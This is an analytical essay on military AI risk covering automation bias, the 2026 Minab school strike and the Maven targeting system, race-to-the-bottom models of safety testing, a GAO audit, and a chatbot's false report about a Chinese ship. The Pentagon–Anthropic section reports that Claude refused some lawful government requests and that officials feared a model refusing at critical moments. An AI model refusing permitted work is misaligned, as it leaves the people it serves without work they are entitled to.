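Older automated systems have also contributed to errors of this kind. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three people. The Patriot system tracks and classifies objects automatically, and recognises friendly aircraft through a radio exchange called "identification friend or foe". Horowitz and Kahn describe failures in both the tracking and the identification. An error in an automated decision aid set off a series of human and machine failures, which the army's established practice of relying on the automated settings made worse. A more sceptical operator might have prevented one of the accidents, but later crews would still have followed the same practice.

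Crews can also make the opposite error and reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A general instruction to trust machines less could have helped the Patriot crews, but it would not have prevented the attack on Flight 655.

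### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, at least one US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Sources differ on the death toll. A UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) gives at least 165, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) about 180. Bloomberg's lower figure of 123 counts only children.

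The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The school had its own entrance, a playground and a website, but the US target database still listed the building as part of the military site.

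An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the tool was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The site was also unlikely to get much attention, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had focused more on Iran's missiles than on its navy, according to The New York Times (2026).

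The review of targets before the war was hurried. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, reports that planners added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks. Then negotiations with Iran collapsed, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the school, and confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout.

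Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have questioned the entry, but cuts had reduced their team at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, from ten people to one. No member of the team reviewed the site. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

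People who have looked into the strike disagree about how much AI contributed to it. The former officials and other sources who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed the people who had built the target lists. They said the base was probably a "deliberate" target, one that planners had chosen in advance, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. In the last day or two before a strike, human reviewers would normally look over each target and send anything odd for computer analysis, which can compare old and new satellite images. Reviewers who saw only an outdated entry would have had little reason to request this analysis. On this view, more AI might have saved the school, which even a simple internet search could have found.

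In September 2026 Bloomberg reported the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry, which remains unpublished. Officials involved in the inquiry agreed that the intelligence was wrong and the imagery old, but they also cited heavy dependence on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times's summary. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

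These accounts are more compatible than they look. All of them start from a false database entry, which is wrong input data rather than a malfunction. If Maven could not detect old intelligence, as Palantir's answer implies, then the software worked as designed, and some users wrongly assumed it would warn them and took the absence of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound. This would be an error of omission, the form of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not test.

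We should treat this explanation as tentative. The account of overreliance comes from unnamed officials describing a document that no outsider has read, and Albergotti's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. Nobody seriously disputes that, but it doesn't establish what the person relied on.

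It is also unclear whether the strike would have happened without AI. The false entry was years old, so a slower campaign could have hit the school too. But armed forces don't attack every target the law allows, partly because they lack the capacity. Shereshevsky argues that decision-support systems remove this limit, giving the example of human analysts who find 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. CSIS's comparison suggests that with earlier methods the United States could have hit only 100 targets on the first day, and a minor naval compound might not have been among them.

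### How many targets people can check

Suppose 20 teams review targets around the clock, and each team needs an hour per target. They can review 20 × 24 = 480 targets in 24 hours. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. At that pace, the teams would have to skip more than half of the targets or spend less than half an hour on each.

| Time per target | Targets that 20 teams clear in 24 hours | Teams needed to clear 1,000 in 24 hours |
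|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 120 | 167 |
| 1 hour | 480 | 42 |
| 30 minutes | 960 | 21 |
| 10 minutes | 2,880 | 7 |

The number of teams and the hour per target are illustrative, as the real figures are not public. The same 20 teams could review 1,000 targets once in 50 hours, so starting a few days early might have been enough, provided that the teams had no other work and the list stopped growing. They could also have kept up with the average of about 340 strikes a day over the first 38 days. The shortage would have been worst at the start of the war, when staff had the least experience of how the system behaved in combat.

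The teams could not have kept up with Maven itself. At its reported maximum of 1,000 recommendations an hour, their backlog would grow by 980 an hour. In practice commanders would discard most of the recommendations, but somebody still has to decide which ones to examine closely. If software also makes that choice, reviewers see only what it has selected.

Even without the cuts, the civilian-harm team could have reviewed only a small share of the first day's targets. At one target an hour, one person can review 12 in 12 hours, or about 1% of the list. The original team of ten could have reviewed 120, or 12%. It would therefore have had a fair chance of reviewing the school only if it had prioritised the targets nearest to civilians. To do that, it would have needed better information about where civilians were than the target database provided.

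The reviews at Minab resemble Sagan's redundant safety devices, since several people checked the target but all of them depended on one old record. The New York Times found that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. More time would not have helped a reviewer who spent it looking at the same record.

### What makes a human check effective

A reviewer needs information that the machine's recommendation does not depend on. For a building, this could be a recent satellite image or a public map. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope to automate the comparison with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Minab is a strong argument for such a check, because Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, but we can't estimate from one case chosen in hindsight how many mismatches it would raise across thousands of targets. If most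 were false alarms, reviewers might start to ignore them. The same uncertainty applies to Palantir's new tools, for which there are no public results.

Reviewers also need to see what the software has left out. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias from what it calls the "triage trap". In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system filters out the alternatives and shows a single "best" target, so even a commander without automation bias could approve the wrong one. Training commanders to be sceptical will not help much if they cannot see the alternatives.

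Screen design can encourage checking. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the most effective designs make users assess an output critically and verify it independently. Explanations have a more mixed record. They made Israeli personnel more willing to accept the system's recommendations, which helps only if the recommendations are right. Kahn and colleagues note that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

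Training probably helps, but the evidence is limited to narrow tasks. It includes the West Point results and a randomised experiment by Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, in which brief training made US government intelligence analysts better at telling AI-generated images from real ones. Neither study followed people into their daily work, where they would have less time and meet fewer errors.

Even a well-trained reviewer needs permission to reject an AI system's recommendation. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute warns that soldiers may shift responsibility onto an AI system by telling themselves that it recommended or confirmed their choice. Shifting responsibility is easier when approving a target takes one click and questioning it delays an operation. In the carrier crews that the Berkeley researchers studied, by contrast, anyone could stop the work. An armed force could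 copy this arrangement by making target vetting compulsory and holding back any target that no one has had time to vet. Commanders would then strike fewer targets on the first day, which is a real military disadvantage.

Sagan found that organisations often fail to learn from the errors they miss. The US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, according to Associated Press (2026), but more than 120 days later it had not released its findings. It may have corrected its procedures privately, but allies that use similar databases and legislators who decide whether to restore the civilian-harm team still have to rely on leaks.

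The best way to find out whether a check works is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test security staff this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. The same method could measure how many fewer errors reviewers catch when they have ten minutes per target instead of an hour.

Human checks sometimes work in the field. For example, officials caught the chatbot's error about the Chinese ship shortly before the planned interception. Armed forces don't publish how many wrong targets or false reports their reviewers stop, so outsiders can't tell whether that catch was typical or lucky.

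## How competition between states reduces safety margins

Checking an AI system properly takes time and staff, so a government that expects a rival to field one first may cut its safety margin, meaning the testing, review time and spare staff that let an organisation catch an error before it does harm. The incentive to do this is called race pressure. Researchers have modelled it mathematically since at least 2013, and US policy in 2026 provides a real case to compare with the models.

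### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

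Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ determines how much skill matters. If µ is small, a team can make up for almost any lack of skill by skimping on safety.

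Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, where µ is the importance of skill. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, from the extra risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. At equilibrium the gain and loss are equal, so s = µ/(en) and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The danger therefore rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important.

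More surprisingly, the danger can also rise with information. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker. When every capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are strong. Close races are more common than races in which every team is weak, so disaster is generally more likely when capabilities are public. The opposite can be true when enmity (e) and µ are both low. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability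 and 42% if all capabilities are public.

This matters for policy because governments often propose openness as a way to calm rivals. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that openness usually helps once the model allows for luck. In its model, a state with a lower score can still win, whereas in the 2013 model the highest score always wins. A parameter called decisiveness sets how often a small lead turns into victory. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, openness mainly helps states discover how far apart they are, which leads them to compete less.

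Military AI competition also has no single endpoint. Both sides field many systems, and the side that is behind can have an accident too. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly addressed this by extending their model so that the loser's precautions also affect the risk. The race was more dangerous in this version, because a state that takes precautions loses speed but controls only part of the total risk.

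### When safer technology raises the risk

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, two states are each developing a military AI system. Each state can test its system fully, which leaves a 2% risk of a serious accident, or cut testing, which leaves a 10% risk. Winning the competition is worth 100. If both states make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one cuts testing, its chance rises to 80%. A state whose system has a serious accident loses L.

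Cutting testing raises a state's chance of winning by 30 percentage points whatever its rival does, from 50% to 80% if the rival tests and from 20% to 50% if the rival cuts testing too. If winning is worth 100, that is an expected gain of 30. Cutting testing also raises the risk of an accident by 8 percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 0.08L, where L is the loss from an accident. A state therefore gains on average by cutting testing when L is below 375. If L is 500, the added expected loss is 40, so both states test.

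Now suppose better technology means that a state that cuts faces a 4% accident risk instead of 10%. The extra risk adds an expected loss of only 0.02 × 500 = 10, so both states cut. Their odds are still 50-50, but each state's accident risk has doubled from 2% to 4%.

| Expected value to one state (L = 500) | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Test fully (2% risk) | 40 | 10 |
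| Cut testing, old technology (10% risk) | 30 | 0 |
| Cut testing, new technology (4% risk) | 60 | 30 |

The new technology creates a prisoner's dilemma. Cutting is the better choice in both columns, so both states cut and each gets 30, although each would have got 40 if both had tested.

At L = 500, a state gains by cutting testing whenever the risk from a barely tested system is below 8%. An improvement that brings this risk to between 2% and 8% therefore leaves both states less safe than they were with the older technology. The improvement would have to bring the risk below 2% to make them safer. The result also depends on how much a state gains by cutting testing. If a state that cut testing while its rival did not improved its odds only to 55-45, the gain would be 5, and both states would keep testing even with the new technology.

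Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found the same effect in a more detailed model and called it risk compensation. In the model, two states learn about a dangerous technology through three levels of knowledge, and a state that reaches the third can deploy safely. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

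In one example, two states have fairly low enmity and one is ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states always deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, they can hold back unless the state that is behind catches up. Above 20%, they can hold back until one of them has learned to use it safely. Research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

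Stafford and colleagues apply this to fully autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from fielding them because they fear horrific mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety might persuade governments to go ahead while substantial risks remain. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who may deploy the dangerous version anyway, so any safety improvement helps. The result also held when an accident mainly harmed the state that caused it, as in the illustration. Stafford and colleagues give the historical example of aviation accidents in the United States, which killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War as the US military moved quickly from biplanes to jets.

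The two main models give different answers about which races are the most dangerous. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, close races are the most dangerous, because a team far behind can't win even by abandoning all precautions and so has no reason to abandon them. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues found that a state some way behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up, provided that enmity is high and its weaker technology has a fair chance of winning. In their model, the state that is behind always has some chance, and catching up lets it get the same performance at lower risk. This suggests that a leader could sometimes reduce the danger by helping its rival. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in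 return.

A state has little reason to be careful alone. In the illustration with the new technology, a state that tests while its rival cuts testing gets 10 instead of 30. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI companies. It models three companies in the period between the automation of machine-learning engineering and the arrival of AI that outperforms all human scientists. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the companies race and 69 months under a common rule on research. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Making every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while a common rule on research reduces it to 4%. The 75% is an assumption from a published scenario, so the comparison between policies is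 more informative than the percentages.

### An experiment with human players

These models assume that states calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They paired 338 participants online, and each participant played a company in a technology race. In every round, players chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The player who got furthest won a prize, but each unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose all the money from the task. For a player who always chose unsafe development, this chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

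The results did not support either of the researchers' preregistered predictions. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate measure of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The best predictor was the other player's most recent choice. When a player was level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, their odds of switching to unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was only marginally significant and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

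The finding about rivals came from an exploratory analysis and doesn't establish cause. A defence ministry also has more advisers and more at stake than an online volunteer. Still, the results suggest a weakness in the worked example, where a state weighs the gain from cutting safety against the harm from an accident, and its rival's choice doesn't affect the decision. The participants seem to have paid more attention to the rival than to the size of the risk. If officials behave the same way, reassuring each side about the other may do more to slow a race than increasing the losses a state would suffer from an accident.

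### Speed as official policy

The United States has openly said that it will accept some risk of error in exchange for speed. Secretary Pete Hegseth of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, called military AI a race in which "speed wins" in a strategy memo dated 9 January. He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The memo does not define alignment, but the term usually means that an AI system does what its developers and users intend, so imperfect alignment would include many malfunctions.

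The memo sets out procedures based on this judgement. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not imposed by law, and Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where he wants obstacles removed. Suppliers must make it possible to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, and this is to be a primary criterion in choosing what to buy. Unless a supplier gives testers early access, testing, security approval and installation must all fit into those 30 days. Officials must report each month on how fast the leading projects deploy their systems. The unclassified text also calls for measures of use and of effect on missions, but not of error rates or accidents.

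Hegseth argues for speed partly because commercial AI models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", so soldiers who wait months for approval will be using worse ones. He also argues in the memo that the United States has advantages no other military can match, including data from two decades of operations, and will lose its lead if it uses them slowly. Giving operators systems early should bring feedback within days and allow updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". In a speech that month, quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Hegseth called staffing and committee cycles of months and years unacceptable.

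This argument has some merit. Newer models make fewer factual errors on some tests, so a slow approval process can cause mistakes by keeping older models in use. Adopting AI quickly can also save a lot of work. According to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael said that AI could draft in five hours a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Learning from failure works well for tasks like this, where errors do little harm and are easy to notice, since someone will presumably read the report before it is sent. It works much less well for target recommendations, because an error may kill people before anyone notices it, and for failures so rare that a few weeks of use will not reveal them.

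### The audit of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on how the Pentagon was carrying out its "responsible AI" plans. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, according to Military Times (2026), and 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete as of April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told the GAO that more collaboration could have helped with problems they faced in that period.

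The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, out of more than 300 in development. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, KJZZ reports. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, which are non-binding guidance.

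The audit is good evidence that safety margins were thin, but weaker evidence that competition with other states was the cause, since any large organisation might have similar problems. Some of the gaps predate the January memo. The DoD Inspector General found that two founding documents for the Pentagon's AI office were still in draft in June 2024, leaving its responsibilities unclear. Officials blamed the council's long break on other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI, and said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured.

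Pressure to compete with other states could still have influenced which work came first. Three Democratic senators wrote in September that agencies seemed to have put faster adoption ahead of governance. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to address the vacancies and give the council a formal charter, but had not carried them out by 22 October. The senators' explanation will look more convincing if the vacancies remain long after the restructuring ends while the projects in the January memo get the staff they need.

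Domestic deadlines can lead to the same shortcuts in testing as competition with a foreign rival. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) describes the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors that crashed four times during development, killing 30 US service members. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 of the 30. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. Ending the rivalry with China would therefore not be enough to guarantee careful testing in the United States.

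### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also try to limit how armed forces use its AI. In early 2026, Anthropic was negotiating a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million and wanted to keep its restrictions on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own and that AI surveillance raises ethical and civil concerns.

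The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, in line with the January memo, which requires "any lawful use" terms in the department's AI contracts. It held that a private company should not decide how the military operates. Officials also said that commanders could not be certain the model would perform a lawful task when they needed it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence.

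After the talks broke down, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation. The military was then still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

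The two main court rulings reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Lin permanently blocked the designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports her finding that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That case involved a different law, which covers anyone able to deny or disrupt the operation of a technology, whether or not they mean harm. The appeals court also rejected the retaliation claim, attributing the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract terms. Lin's ruling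 appears to remain in force.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were both worried about reliability. Anthropic feared that a model might choose the wrong target, while the Pentagon feared that it might refuse to help at a critical moment. The rulings were based on free speech, fair procedure and procurement law, so they do not settle whether current models are accurate enough for autonomous weapons. The dispute suggests that one company's restrictions are a weak safeguard if the customer can buy from competitors, as Gan's model would predict. The same restrictions would be a stronger safeguard if every major supplier adopted them.

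### What outsiders know about China and Russia

The models apply only if at least two states feel the pressure. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite his remark as an example of how large the prize can look to a leader. Some scholars in China have written about a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. The Chinese government has also invested heavily in making its own advanced chips. These examples are evidence of ambition, but they don't show much about how carefully either country tests its military AI.

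The main public evidence on how rigorously Russia and China test their AI systems is an American judgement. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI wrote that both countries were likely to field systems that had been tested less rigorously than comparable American ones and might be unsafe. Scharre agrees that both countries care less about safety, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones. This evidence is a reason for concern, but it is indirect. Neither China nor Russia publishes audits like the GAO's, so the weaknesses of American systems are better documented.

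If the United States overestimated China's progress in AI, it could cut its own testing to catch up with a rival that was actually behind. It made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Soviet leaders encouraged this belief, hoping that the Americans would give up, but the United States sped up its own programme. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

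### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre argues that competition in military AI is not an arms race in the strict sense. In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more comparable rivals, caused by their competition. Normal growth was about 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race was above 10%. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and most investment in it is private and unrelated to weapons.

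The spending figure is six years old, and military use of AI has grown enormously since then, so the figure can't settle whether Wallace's definition applies today. But Scharre's main argument does not depend on it. He prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make others less safe, and their responses can leave everyone worse off. This can happen even when states spend modest sums. Scharre worries that armed forces that believe they are in a race will shorten testing, whether or not an economist would call it a race. The worked example doesn't require spending to grow either, only a belief that fielding a system sooner will bring an advantage.

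The phrase "AI arms race" may still affect what governments do. Scharre advises governments to avoid it because it may encourage other states to take shortcuts. Hegseth's memo uses it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used the idea of a race with China to justify lower safety standards than defence systems normally have to meet. They point out that American engineers developed formal limits on risk during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, later recommended limiting deaths from nuclear power to 100 a year per million people.

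This history shows that a state can keep strict standards while competing with a dangerous rival. But Starr's limit was for civilian power stations, which were not part of the race. The weapons programme had been less cautious. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later calculations showed this was very unlikely, but some scientists were still worried when the United States tested the first bomb in 1945. The United States had pressed ahead partly because it feared a German bomb.

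### Why armed forces want reliable weapons

A stronger objection to the models is that armed forces have their own reasons to test. A weapon that fails in combat can lose the battle or kill the soldiers who use it, and commanders want control over their own forces. Scharre notes that military equipment is often tougher than similar commercial products, even when this makes it heavier or harder to use. Military Times quotes Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". On this view, cutting tests is a mistake that a well-run military would avoid even without an agreement with its rivals.

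In the worked example, a state that cuts testing risks an accident but never loses fighting power. If poorly tested systems often broke down in battle, cutting testing might improve a state's odds of winning to only 55-45, or even make it more likely to lose. Both states would then test. Whether states cut testing therefore depends largely on how often a hurried system fails where its own side can see it.

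Militaries have a mixed safety record. The US submarine service has an extremely low accident rate because of its rigorous procedures, but elsewhere armed forces accept accidents as part of the job. More than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war from 2006 to 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. In peacetime, a military gets little realistic feedback on how a new system would perform against an enemy, so it may not know how unreliable the system is. Even slow procurement can put production ahead of testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

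Self-interest also gives an army more reason to fix faulty software that destroys its own vehicles than to prevent errors that kill civilians in another country, as in Minab, or alarm a foreign navy. Much of the harm from those errors falls on people the army does not answer to. Competition between states is therefore likely to do the most damage to the checks that protect outsiders, because a commander can skip them without making the weapon less effective in battle.

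## How one state's error becomes a crisis between states

When one state's AI malfunctions and harms another country, that country's leaders see a missile or a boarding party, but not the faulty software behind it. They have to guess whether it was deliberate, and their guess can matter more than the error itself.

### Why an error can look like an attack

The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, or because he fears the other is afraid of being shot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and it is the mechanism behind crisis instability.

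A simple calculation shows when the fear is dangerous. Suppose a state's warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of days without an attack. As with the fraud software, the probability that an alarm is real depends on how common attacks are.

| Chance of an attack that day, before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
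| 1 in 10 | 92% |

The state can strike at once or wait. If the alarm is false, striking starts a needless war, which does harm W. If the alarm is real, waiting lets the enemy strike first, which does extra damage D. When the chance that the alarm is real is p, striking is better if pD is greater than (1 − p)W, or when p is greater than W/(W + D). If W is 100, a state whose forces would mostly survive an attack might have a D of 25, and it should strike only if it is more than 80% sure the alarm is real. A state that would lose most of its forces might have a D of 150, and it should strike if it is more than 40% sure. Only the second state would strike in the middle row of the table.

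A rival that knows a state may strike on a false alarm has more reason to expect an attack. It therefore becomes quicker to strike too, which gives the first state more to fear. This spiral, which Schelling described as reciprocal fear, is weak if both sides' forces can survive a first strike, because neither then gains much by striking quickly.

Even precautions can increase the fear, because of the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell preparations for one from the other. A navy that sends more ships after an unexplained incident may only want to protect itself, but it will look much like a navy preparing to attack. AI could make such judgements harder. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that leaders may find it difficult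 to estimate a rival's strength when so much of it is software. It adds that AI could also reduce this uncertainty by improving intelligence about rivals.

Writers on escalation distinguish inadvertent escalation, which starts with a deliberate act, from accidental escalation, which starts with something nobody in authority ordered, such as a missile launching during maintenance. After an accident, a government can truthfully say that it did not mean to do it, but if it ordered the act, such as boarding a ship, it has to explain why.

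A faulty decision-support system will usually lead to the inadvertent kind, because a person believes the output and acts on it deliberately. An autonomous weapon that fires by mistake would cause the accidental kind. CNAS describes a case harder to classify, in which an autonomous system follows its programming but does something its commander would not have wanted at that moment. A human crew can understand an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but a machine with fixed rules may keep applying them after the situation has changed, and the other side may think the government operating it chose to be aggressive.

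### The Chinese ship

The best-documented case of an AI error nearly causing such an incident is the planned interception of the Chinese ship during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen reported it for CNN on 18 September 2026.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command was investigating a ship in the Middle East, using intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. The analyst gave a chatbot classified intercepts and open-source material, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst missed the error and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military.

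Commanders believed the report and prepared to intercept the ship. Boarding teams were getting ready and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They learned that an AI chatbot had helped write it and had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

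The whole account rests on four unnamed sources. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), which relayed much of CNN's text, all four described the plan to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and only two said that aircraft were in the air. The two most quoted phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", came from a single source.

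The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command did not respond to CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that US Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. The Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed or denied the story since. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Without knowing which model or prompt the analyst used, outsiders cannot tell whether a newer model would have made the same mistake.

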